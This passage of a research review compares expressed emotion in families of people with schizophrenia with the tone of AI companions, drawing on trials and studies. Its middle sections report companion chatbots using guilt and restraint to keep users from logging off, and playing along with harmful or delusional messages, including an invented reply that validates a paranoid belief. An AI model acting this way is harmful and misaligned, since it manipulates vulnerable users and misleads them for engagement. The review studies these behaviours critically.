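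Recent evidence is still limited after four decades of research. A Cochrane review from October 2024, *Are interventions aimed at people with schizophrenia and their families more effective than standard care?*, included 26 trials with 1,985 patients, but only four trials, with 229 participants, contributed to the main estimate for relapse. Patients whose families received treatment had 0.66 times the risk of relapse (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.89). If 50 out of 100 patients relapsed with standard care, about 33 would relapse with family treatment, though the number could plausibly be between 25 and 45. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because participants usually knew which treatment they were getting.

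The Cochrane review accepted only trials that reported results for both the patient and a family member. In the commentary *Schizophrenia is a family matter*, Shaw (2025) points out that this rule may have excluded relevant evidence. Older and broader reviews agree that family treatment reduces relapse, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, although its size is not.

### What else the trials changed

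None of this proves that lower EE prevented the relapses, because the treatments changed several things at once. Relatives learned about the illness, met other families and had a professional to call when things went wrong. Leff's team also deliberately increased the social distance between patients and relatives. A patient who sees less of his mother may do better even if she is as critical as before.

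Better adherence to medication could also explain part of the effect, since a relative who understands the drugs may be better at making sure the patient takes them. *A systematic review of the international published literature relating to quality of institutional care for people with longer term mental health problems* cites pooled trials with 369 participants in which family treatment led to one more patient taking medication as prescribed for about every seven treated. However, the Cochrane reviewers found the evidence too inconsistent to pool and were very uncertain whether family treatment helps patients take their medication. Adherence is also a less likely explanation in trials such as Leff's, where the researchers kept every patient on medication.

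If family treatment works mainly by reducing EE, it should reduce EE reliably, but the evidence that it does is weak. In the Cochrane review, treated relatives were 3.9 times as likely to move from high to low EE, but this estimate comes from two trials with 72 participants and has a confidence interval of 1.11 to 13.71. Lippi concludes that short educational programmes do not affect EE, and that when longer treatment lowers EE, it tends to return to its earlier level within three years. Yet programmes of ten weeks or less reduced relapse in the older meta-analysis. If both findings are right, short programmes must reduce relapse in some other way, perhaps by helping relatives notice early warning signs.

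An even bigger problem for the theory is that treatments that leave out the family can work about as well as those that include it. In Hogarty's trial, teaching patients social skills worked as well as family treatment in the first year. The older meta-analysis compared the two approaches in six studies and found almost no difference on average (r = .01), but the studies disagreed sharply. Three favoured family treatment, two favoured patient treatment and one found no difference. The overall result is compatible with the diathesis-stress account, because a patient who copes better with criticism should need less protection from it. But it also fits the simpler idea that patients do better when somebody competent gives them and their families regular attention.

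To isolate the effect of EE, a trial would have to give both groups the same education, support and medication, but teach only one group of relatives to be less critical or intrusive. Researchers would then measure EE again before any relapses occurred, to see whether it had changed first. The existing trials suggest that family life probably has some influence on relapse, but it is unknown how much of that influence comes from criticism or overinvolvement. *Culturally adapting family interventions for people with schizophrenia in Indonesia* still describes the essential elements of family treatment as unclear.

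### What perceived criticism adds

Perceived criticism, the patient's own rating, reflects the patient's experience more closely than the interview does. In a 1989 study, Hooley and Teasdale asked 39 depressed patients, "How critical is your spouse of you?" Their answers explained more of the variation in relapse than EE and marital distress combined.

This suggests that the patient's experience of criticism matters more than the number of critical remarks an observer counts. Two wives may make the same remark about the washing-up but upset only one of the husbands. An observer would give both wives the same score for criticism, but the husbands might rate them very differently.

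However, the patient's rating is harder to interpret as a cause because it combines what the relative does with how the patient takes it. People who are sensitive to criticism may be prone to relapse for other reasons, and they may have made the relationship more tense themselves. Low mood at the time does not seem to explain the finding, but a lasting trait such as sensitivity to rejection might.

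The two measures are therefore most useful together. If a relative makes few critical comments in the interview but the patient feels constantly criticised, changing the relative's behaviour may achieve little, and helping the patient handle criticism may work better.

### Which component matters in which culture?

Steven López and colleagues (2004) compared Mexican American and Anglo-American families of people with schizophrenia. Criticism from relatives predicted relapse among the Anglo-American patients but not among the Mexican American patients, who were less likely to relapse if their relatives were warmer. Researchers who only classified families as high-EE or low-EE would miss this difference.

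The meaning of criticism may also vary. In a 2006 study by Irwin Rosenfarb and colleagues, critical and intrusive behaviour by relatives was associated with worse outcomes for white patients but better outcomes for African American patients. One possible reason is that patients in some families take blunt criticism as a sign that their relatives care. If so, counting critical remarks would measure different things in different homes, even if every rater followed the manual.

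These findings seem to conflict with the meta-analysis by Ma and colleagues, in which high EE predicted relapse about equally well in Western and Eastern studies. But that meta-analysis compared broad regions, so it could not show differences between Mexican American and Anglo-American families, who live in the same region. It also compared the overall high-EE label, which could predict relapse equally well in two places for different reasons, such as criticism in one and overinvolvement in the other. Research teams had often adapted the scoring to local norms too, which would tend to hide cultural differences.

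Studies of particular ethnic groups are too few and small to establish that criticism is harmless in Mexican American families, but they are good reason to test warmth as a separate predictor. A household with little criticism and little warmth counts as low in expressed emotion (EE), but it may not protect a patient as well as a warm one.

### The charge of blaming families

Critics have long objected that EE holds families responsible for the course of a relative's illness. The objection has force because, as Leff recalls, several theorists from the 1950s to the 1970s claimed that parents drove their children mad, and R. D. Laing became a cult figure among the young for such ideas. Steven Hirsch and Leff reviewed the literature and found no substantial evidence for any of these theories. Lippi writes that some parents still blame themselves for causing the illness, and links this guilt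 to the old theory of the "schizophrenic mother".

EE researchers reply that they study what happens after someone becomes ill, and that a high rating describes a relationship under strain. Leff thought that families do not produce schizophrenia but may influence its course for better or worse. His team found that much of the relatives' anger came from not recognising difficult behaviour as part of the illness. A father who thinks his son is lazy will treat him differently from one who knows that loss of motivation is a symptom. Norheim and colleagues suggest that overinvolvement may be a normal reaction to caring for someone with psychosis.

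This reply answers the charge that families are at fault, but it leaves open whether their behavior causes relapse. A mother can be exhausted, well-meaning and badly informed, and her criticism can still make her son worse. Some clinicians have distanced themselves further from the earlier theories. McFarlane, in *Family interventions for schizophrenia and the psychoses*, writes that family psychoeducation explicitly rejects the assumption that family pathology causes relapse, although its original goal was to prevent relapse by reducing high EE. That rejection and that goal are compatible only if criticism can contribute to relapse without being a sign of family pathology.

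The strain explanation also suggests that relatives may become less critical if somebody helps them. In the Norwegian study, relatives who felt better supported by health professionals were less critical of the patient, even after the researchers adjusted for the patient's condition and the relative's own health. The study cannot show that support reduced criticism, since staff may find it easier to work with relatives who are less critical to begin with.

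## Which parts of expressed emotion have a counterpart in an AI companion?

Relatives become critical or overinvolved partly because caring for someone who is ill is exhausting. An AI companion doesn't have this burden, but its messages can still contain complaints, pleas and affection. The table lists the components of expressed emotion (EE), along with warmth and contact time, and gives the closest equivalent of each in a companion's messages. The example remarks are invented.

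| Component | A relative talking about the patient | A companion writing to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | "She never helps around the house." | "You never tell me anything any more." |
| Hostility | "I can't stand having him here." | "You're pathetic." |
| Emotional overinvolvement | "I haven't had a day to myself in years." | "You're all I have. Please don't go out tonight." |
| Warmth | "He's good company, and I do feel for him." | "I'm so glad you told me that." |
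| Contact time | Hours a week face to face | Hours or messages a week |

### Criticism and hostility

Criticism from AI companions seems to be rare, but the evidence is indirect. In the Elon survey, for instance, few companion users said their chatbot had hurt their feelings. No known study has counted critical comments in companion logs using the rules of the Camberwell Family Interview.

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analysed screenshots of companion chats posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used software to score every message for eight emotions, and kept the 17,822 conversations in which the user expressed at least one of them strongly. The companions' messages contained slightly less anger and disgust than the users' did. People tend to post startling exchanges, so ordinary chats may contain even less. But the scores do not show whether the companions'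 anger was aimed at the user. Role-play was one of the two main themes in the collection, and a companion playing a villain may rage at another character.

Role-play also makes hostility hard to interpret. Some users ask for a jealous or sarcastic partner and enjoy the insults. A rater who followed the rules for rating families would score that companion as hostile, just as they would a father who says he can't stand his son, even though the companion is playing a part the user chose.

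### Overinvolvement and the goodbye audit

Overinvolvement has a clearer counterpart. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times on each app, starting a new account or a fresh conversation each time, and two of them judged whether the reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

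Goodbyes are worth studying because many people say goodbye to chatbots. The same team found a farewell in 12% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose above half in the longest conversations.

Across five of the six apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so a companion app can evidently operate without them. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which gave it less reason to keep people talking.

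The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 US adults, who chatted with a bot named Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average number of messages the participant then sent |
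|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | "Goodbye and take care." | Not manipulative | 0.23 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Hurt at being left | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hint of something to miss | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 |
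| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | (Carries on as before) | 3% | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Most of these replies have little to do with overinvolvement. A good host might say "You're leaving already?", and a hint of unfinished news works like a cliffhanger. Only expressing hurt at being left and trying to restrain the user resemble the distress and intrusiveness that expressed emotion raters listen for. Those two tactics appeared in at most 13% of the goodbyes on the five apps, about a third of the headline figure.

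The audit also didn't cover long relationships, since every companion was responding to a new user after four exchanges. If the PolyBuzz rate held over time, someone who said goodbye every night would receive about 18 manipulative replies a month, but nobody has checked whether the rate rises or falls as the conversation history grows. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some of the manipulative replies may have been specific to a character rather than typical of the app.

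In the experiment, all five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than a polite farewell did. Participants' ratings of their own feelings suggested that they stayed out of curiosity or anger, not guilt or enjoyment. Many stayed only to object or to be polite. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. One participant, after repeated pleas, reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". In another experiment by the same team, needy and coercive replies made people most want to quit the app. The hurt reply, which is the closest to overinvolvement, was both weak at keeping people chatting and off-putting. Neither experiment measured mood or health.

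In families, criticism is the component of expressed emotion most clearly linked to relapse, but companions seem to produce little of it. Pleading, which resembles overinvolvement, is common on some apps, but the meta-analysis by Ma and colleagues found no significant link between overinvolvement and relapse. We therefore cannot infer from the family findings how much harm, if any, a pleading companion does.

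### Users who look after their companion

An AI companion can also put the user in the role of carer. An overinvolved mother does too much for her son, whereas a companion whose messages express hurt or loneliness invites the user to do things for it.

Some users accept the role of caretaker. *Emotional Reliance on AI* (Cheong, Chen and colleagues) describes research by Laestadius and colleagues (2024) in which some Replika users felt obliged to care for the bot or appease it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. It also reprints a Reddit post by someone who knew that Replika was a program but still worried about how it could go on if its user were one day unable to talk to it. Accounts like this show that the feeling exists, but not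 how common it is, because they come from people who chose to write about it.

De Freitas (2026) suggests in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that users find it hard to leave a companion that appears upset because they are attached to it as a source of comfort and feel an urge to protect anyone who seems distressed. De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on users who are more attached, and that users who feel responsible for a companion will invest less in other people. Neither prediction has been tested. Guilt played no part in the goodbye experiment, which counts slightly against the theory, but few people would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier.

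EE has no scale for this reversal of roles. A rater could stretch overinvolvement to cover it, but a user who stays home because her companion is "lonely" has a different problem from a man whose mother won't let him go out.

### Warmth and mirroring

Companions are usually warm. In the Reddit screenshots, their messages contained more joy, love and optimism than the users' messages, and the gap was largest for love and optimism.

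Chu and colleagues also paired each user's message with the companion's reply. For all eight emotions, the strongest emotion in the reply matched the strongest in the message more often than chance would predict, although the overall association was modest (0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1). Replies to sad, angry or frightened messages were less joyful, and replies to sad messages were also slightly more optimistic, as a supportive friend's might be. When a user's message contained a burst of one emotion, the reply contained more of that emotion than the companion's average message in that conversation.

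People who feel close to each other mirror each other's emotions, so a companion's mirroring may help users bond with it. If a depressed user sends a sad message, a sad reply may make her feel understood, or it may keep her attention on what made her sad. Chu and colleagues could not tell which effect such replies had because they had only the text of the conversations. The conversations in their screenshots averaged about six messages, too few to show whether a companion's tone drifts over months.

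Warmth may do little to identify users at risk, because the score is high for nearly everyone. The goodbye replies varied much more between apps, from none on Flourish to more than half on PolyBuzz.

### Contact time

Contact time is the easiest part of the comparison to measure. The London researchers relied on families' accounts of how they spent the day, whereas a chat log can record the time of every message. Even so, the log may be a misleading measure of contact. De Freitas describes interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked, and it is doubtful whether an open window counts as company.

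In a chat, tone can also affect contact time directly, because a plea at the end of a session may prolong it. The effect in the experiment was small in absolute terms. The most effective reply, which hinted that the user would miss something by leaving, kept people about 82 seconds longer than a polite farewell. Once a day for a year, that would add up to about eight hours, less than a quarter of what the London studies counted as high contact in a single week.

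### Nurses and case managers can be high-EE too

Researchers have found EE among paid staff as well as relatives, so it may be worth looking for in a chatbot. *Expressed Emotion in Staff Working with the Long-Term Adult Mentally Ill* (Moore, Ball and Kuipers, 1992) studied 35 staff and 61 patients and found a range of EE in how staff described the people in their care. Staff were more critical of patients who were aggressive, sought attention, did little or kept to themselves. Their criticism was not related to stress at work or to their own general health.

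Ferentinos, Douki and colleagues (2024), in *Family in Crisis*, made the first direct comparison between staff and parents. They collected Five-Minute Speech Samples from 22 nurses in halfway houses, which prepare patients for independent living, and from 56 parents of patients living at home. Nurses were highly critical in 54% of their samples and parents in 59%. For overinvolvement, the figures were 46% and 48%.

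These rates are unusually high for staff. Most earlier studies found high expressed emotion in fewer than 40% of staff and almost no overinvolvement. The comparison between nurses and parents also depended on what the researchers adjusted for. When they adjusted for differences between the patients, parents were more overinvolved than nurses. When they also adjusted for the carers' age, sex and education, nurses were more critical than parents.

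The patients' own ratings showed a clearer difference. On the ten-point scale of perceived criticism, patients rated the nurses 3.7 on average and their parents 5.8, although the nurses' speech samples were about as critical as the parents'. The nurses may have kept their opinions to themselves around patients, or criticism from a nurse may be easier to dismiss than criticism from a mother.

It is less certain that staff EE affects patients. Solomon, Alexander and Uhl (2010), in *The relationship of case managers’ expressed emotion to clients’ outcomes*, studied 42 case managers and found that high EE was related to their clients' attitudes to medication and to social contact. Charlesworth (1993), in *Negative Emotion as Predictor of Relapse in Persons with Schizophrenia*, studied 84 residents of board-and-care homes in California. How strongly the homes' operators rejected residents did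 not predict whether they needed more intensive care within six months. Missed medication predicted this need among the men, and a lower dose predicted it among the women. Ferentinos, Douki and colleagues (2024), in *Differential correlates of criticism versus emotional overinvolvement towards patients with schizophrenia*, describe the links between staff EE and patients' outcomes as weak and inconsistent.

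So high EE does not require a family tie, but its effect may depend on how much the relationship matters to the patient. Companions could differ a lot in how much they matter to their users. De Freitas cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. For the average user, then, Replika may be more like a relative and ChatGPT more like a nurse. This may not hold for someone who treats ChatGPT as a girlfriend.

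### Where the comparison breaks

A relative interviewed in private can speak frankly about the patient, and the rater picks up an attitude that may show at home in many ways, including silence. A companion's log contains only what the companion wrote to the user. Asking the companion to talk about the user for five minutes would not fill this gap, because the new text might be unrelated to its other messages. Rating a log is more like watching a family argue than interviewing a relative, and the relapse figures come mostly from interviews. Raters also depend on tone of voice, which typed messages lack.

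The causes of criticism also differ. *Predictors of criticism and emotional over-involvement in relatives of early psychosis patients* describes a study of 91 patients and their relatives. Relatives who were more anxious and had more negative feelings about the illness were more critical at the start and six months later, even after the researchers allowed for the patient's condition. A chatbot has no anxiety to relieve, so its developer would have to change its instructions or training to make it less critical. Companions are easier to study than families in one respect, because researchers can assign a companion's tone at random but cannot do this with relatives.

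A companion also adapts to its user far more readily than a relative does. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in the simulated user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's replies, and vice versa. The simulation is weak evidence of how real people react, but it shows that a chatbot's tone can follow the user's. In families, a patient's illness can provoke criticism, but relatives also have moods and opinions unrelated to the patient. A companion's tone may depend much more on the user, so it will be harder to tell whether the tone made the user worse or the user's state changed the tone.

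Finally, a user who is dissatisfied with a companion can give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation, as Dohnány and colleagues point out. A patient cannot do that with his parents. But resetting a companion may be painful for someone who is attached to it. The company can also change the companion overnight without asking the user, whereas a household rarely changes character that quickly. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and many users wrote as if they had lost someone, according to research that De Freitas reviews.

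### Agreement is missing from the rating

These differences make EE harder to apply, but its most serious gap is that it does not score agreement. Suppose a man with a history of psychosis says that his neighbours are spying on him. His mother replies, "Don't be ridiculous, you're imagining things again." His AI companion replies, "That sounds frightening. You're right to trust your instincts. Keep a note of when they come and go."

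A rater would mark the mother's reply as critical. The companion's reply contains no disapproval, rejection or self-sacrifice. If its other messages were similar, the companion would count as low-EE and would look warm. But it treated a possible delusion as fact and suggested a way to collect more "evidence". A better reply might be, "That sounds frightening, but I don't see a sign that they're watching you. Could you talk to your nurse about it?" Both replies are low-EE, even though one might help him and the other might make him worse.

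Expressed emotion may lack a scale for agreement because researchers developed it to explain relapse among patients living with their families, and few relatives agree with a patient's delusions. By contrast, companion users in the Elon survey complained far more about the AI agreeing with them than about hurt feelings.

The Reddit screenshots contain more direct evidence. Chu and colleagues examined how companions answered messages that a moderation tool had flagged as harmful. They classed 60–70% of replies to sexual and violent messages, and 45% of replies to harassment, as playing along or flirting. Fewer than 10% refused or changed the subject, although polite refusals rose to 12% when the topic was self-harm. They call this pattern "emotional sycophancy", meaning the companion validates the user's feelings whatever they are. The percentages are rough, since the labels from the model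 that sorted the replies matched those of human raters only 61% of the time. Many of these chats were also fiction, where playing along with violence is not the same as endorsing it. The screenshots also don't show whether the agreement harmed anyone, which would take trials to determine.

Accommodation, a concept from psychiatry, comes closer to this problem than EE does. Clinicians who treat anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder use the term when people around a patient go along with the symptoms, for example by rechecking the locks at the patient's request. *Development of a compassion-focused and contextual behavioural environment* reports on questionnaires for residential and hospital units that score accommodation separately from high EE. In an inpatient unit and a therapeutic community, staff scored lower than non-staff members on high EE, but the two groups did not differ significantly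 on accommodation, which suggests that people can be less critical without being less accommodating.

A rating for companions would need its own scale for agreement for the same reason. Without one, the rating could make companions worse, because a developer training a companion to get a low EE score might find it easiest to make it approve of everything. Disagreement does not count as criticism under the EE rules, but a hurried rater or a model judge could easily score it as criticism.

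### The companion as a low-EE setting

An AI companion could be a refuge as well as a source of harm. When a family is highly critical, clinicians often advise a patient with schizophrenia to move into supported housing for a while, as Ferentinos and colleagues note. This advice fits the early London findings on lodgings that Antić recounts. A patient who cannot move out might still get some relief by spending the evening in his room talking to a companion that never responds angrily.

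Cheong and colleagues point out that friends and relatives sometimes answer a confession with "You're being overly sensitive", which a chatbot is unlikely to say. Dohnány and colleagues add that talking to a chatbot carries no risk of rejection, and that some users report feeling happier or less suicidal. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching YouTube. The benefit did not build up over a week of daily use, so companions may relieve loneliness temporarily rather than treat it.

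But the man still lives with his father, who may become more critical if his son spends every evening typing to the companion. The companion may also replace people who were good for him. Dohnány and colleagues worry that socially anxious people will come to prefer chatbots, and so have fewer chances to test their beliefs against other people's views.

It is also unclear what makes a low-EE home protective. Research has concentrated on high-EE relatives, as Treanor, Lobban and Barrowclough (2013) note in *Relatives' responses to psychosis*, and low EE means only that certain behaviour was absent. A calm sister may help because she doesn't nag, but she may also notice that her brother has stopped sleeping and ring his doctor. A companion can match her patience far more easily than it can notice such a change or ring a doctor.

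The refuge hypothesis makes a testable prediction. If companions help by giving people a break from criticism, they should be most helpful to users who rate their relatives as highly critical and make little difference to those whose families are easy to live with. No known study has compared the two groups.

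## What do randomised trials of several weeks show?

Audits and screenshots show what AI companions write, but not whether it changes the people who use them. A trial can show this if it randomly assigns people to different kinds of chatbot and they use them for long enough. Four trials of three or four weeks come closest to meeting these conditions.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied how readily a chatbot agreed with people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they discussed. *A Longitudinal Randomized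 Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using Replika with playing word games.

| Trial | People | Length | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | 12 conversations about personal dilemmas | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday | Five levels of friendliness; emotional or political topics; memory or no memory |
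| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | At least 5 minutes a day | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; open-ended, personal or non-personal topics |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | At least 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games |

### Agreement and satisfaction with other people

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues bears most directly on conversational climate, because its three chatbots differed only in how they responded to people's views. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to agree with the user and support their reasoning. The neutral one set out several points of view, and a second pass through the model removed any validation from its replies. The challenging one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. A fourth group used no chatbot and only filled in surveys at the beginning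 and end.

The participants were US adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They had four conversations a week, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers based the topics on actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do real harm. Agreement is harmless in many everyday conversations, so its effect may be smaller in everyday use.

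Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (an average of 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = -0.03).

The difference in satisfaction is small (d = 0.20), with the two averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. As a correlation, d = 0.20 is about .10, a third of the average correlation between EE and relapse. The outcome, how people felt about their social lives, is also much less serious than a return of psychosis.

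The results also call for caution because satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though the researchers had registered it in advance, and because only one of the four main outcomes, a shift towards seeking advice from AI, differed clearly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how understood people felt by others (d = -0.08), on their willingness to accept that they might be wrong (d = 0.01), or on whether they rated themselves above the average person (d = 0.06).

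The satisfaction result also compares the sycophantic chatbot only with the neutral one, because the group without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys. The gap between them could mean that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that people became less satisfied because the sycophantic chatbot compared so well with their friends and family. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points, and the researchers estimate that this smaller gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. That estimate is less certain than the difference itself, because the researchers could randomly assign which chatbot people used but not how understood they felt.

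They also tested another explanation, that a sycophantic chatbot makes other people look worse by taking the user's side in quarrels. In a separate study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with such a chatbot did not lead participants to blame the other person more, though twelve conversations might.

If the comparison with friends and family is the cause, the harm differs from anything in the EE research, where a critical mother upsets her son by what she says to him. A sycophantic companion may say nothing upsetting, but a woman who talks to it every evening may find her husband's ordinary replies at dinner a little disappointing.

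### Challenging and cold chatbots

The challenging chatbot is the closest any of these trials came to criticism, the component of EE with the best evidence. Compared with people in the sycophantic group, those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt less understood, found the conversations less helpful, felt less good afterwards and were less inclined to follow its advice. They were also less certain that they were right, which may be a benefit when someone is considering something unwise.

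Despite these differences, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot's effect on emotional well-being did not differ from that of the neutral or the challenging one. Dropout also did not differ significantly between the three groups, although participants were being paid to stay. The researchers compared the challenging chatbot directly with the sycophantic one but not with the neutral one, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from being challenged and how much from the lack of praise.

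Challenge also differs from criticism. Suppose a man says he will skip his brother's wedding because of an old quarrel. The challenging chatbot might point out that he had just said he missed his brother. A critical father might say, "You always let this family down." An EE rater would count only the father's remark as critical. The trial therefore suggests that people can tolerate three weeks of disagreement about their plans. No known trial has given people several weeks with a companion that disapproves of them, and an ethics committee might well refuse to allow one.

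The trial by Kirk and colleagues included cold chatbots as well as warm ones. The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the internal activations of a language model, Llama 3.1, while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model more "relationship-seeking": it joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. In a test, the steered model hardly changed when users asked it to behave differently, whereas models given their style by written instructions changed a lot. The steered model's stability matters in a trial of several weeks because participants could otherwise talk a cold chatbot into being friendly.

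Each participant used one of five versions, ranging from -1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), for the whole month. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the two warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the two cold ones, but no more helpful. The gap in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to about 4 at the end, partly because people came to like the cold versions more.

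The coldest version had one unpleasant effect, which appeared when participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study. With the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other four strengths. The cold versions were not critical or hostile, so the result concerns a lack of warmth. It also concerns a single moment. After the full month, people with cold chatbots were in no worse mental health than people with warm ones.

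### What grew over the weeks

A risk factor that works through repeated exposure should have effects that grow, or at least effects that a single conversation does not produce. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the only measure that increased over time was how understood people felt by the chatbot. It rose in the sycophantic and neutral groups, and faster in the sycophantic group. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase must reflect some change in the people, such as growing used to the chatbot's manner.

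No other effect was shown to build up in this way. People's mood after the conversations and their certainty about their own views stayed flat or declined slightly. The shift towards seeking advice from AI appeared early and then persisted. The reported difference in satisfaction covers the three weeks as a whole, so it does not show whether the gap was widening.

A single conversation can have effects of similar size. In another of their studies, 592 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone they trusted. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The questions differed from those in the three-week trial, so the effect sizes are not strictly comparable. But there is better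 evidence that sycophancy has an effect lasting three weeks than that the effect accumulates.

Kirk and colleagues found more change over time than the other trial did. Feeling understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and fell fastest with the warm versions, which seems to contradict the other trial. One team asked about this after every conversation, while the other asked once a week and used a score that also covered feeling connected. Half of the participants in the British trial were also debating government policy, where feeling understood may matter less. Neither difference clearly explains the opposite trends.

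Meanwhile, participants felt sadder each week about their conversations ending. This "separation distress" rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some may simply have been sorry that the study was ending, since 93% said they had enjoyed it.

The researchers sorted participants by whether they came to like and want the chatbot more or less, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. They compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something that they like less and less. About one extra person fell into this group for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. The grouping only describes which way someone's ratings moved in four weeks. It is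 not a diagnosis of dependence, and people in the group could be perfectly well.

To test whether repetition mattered, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot once. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version were no keener on AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. But after a month of weekday conversations, people with a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people with a cold version. This is the best evidence from the four trials that repeated exposure has an effect that a single exposure does not.

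But part of this contrast could come from how recently people had used the chatbot. Those who talked to it every weekday answered the question straight after their last conversation, while those who talked to it once answered after a month without it. The researchers also did not assign people to the two trials at random.

In the month-long trial, half of the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They noticed the memory, and it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, but it did not affect their mental health or how much they liked the chatbot. The trial does not settle whether a companion's behaviour deteriorates as its history grows, because the steering vector held the chatbot's style constant.

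Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to a strength of +0.5. They were lower at +1, where people may have found the chatbot excessive. A climate rating that assumed the warmest companions were the riskiest could therefore rank them wrongly. The typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a strength of about 0.28.

The trial also cannot separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy, because the same vector changed both. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore be due to sycophancy. On a standard test, the model's rate of sycophancy rose from 37% at a vector strength of -1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range than participants experienced.

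### Loneliness and mental health

The trials found little sign that a chatbot's style affects people's mental health within a month. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after, and combined them into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm and cold chatbots led to the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05) and very similar social health (0.04, -0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average effect over four weeks very unlikely.

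The topic mattered slightly more than the style. People who spent the month discussing their emotional lives ended with worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had talked to a chatbot only once, while the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity and did no direct harm, but this again relies on comparing two trials that recruited separately.

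Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or excessive use of it. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three modes of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. ChatGPT replied in text, in a neutral voice, or in an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. Participants discussed whatever they liked, or answered a daily prompt that was either personal ("Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life") or impersonal.

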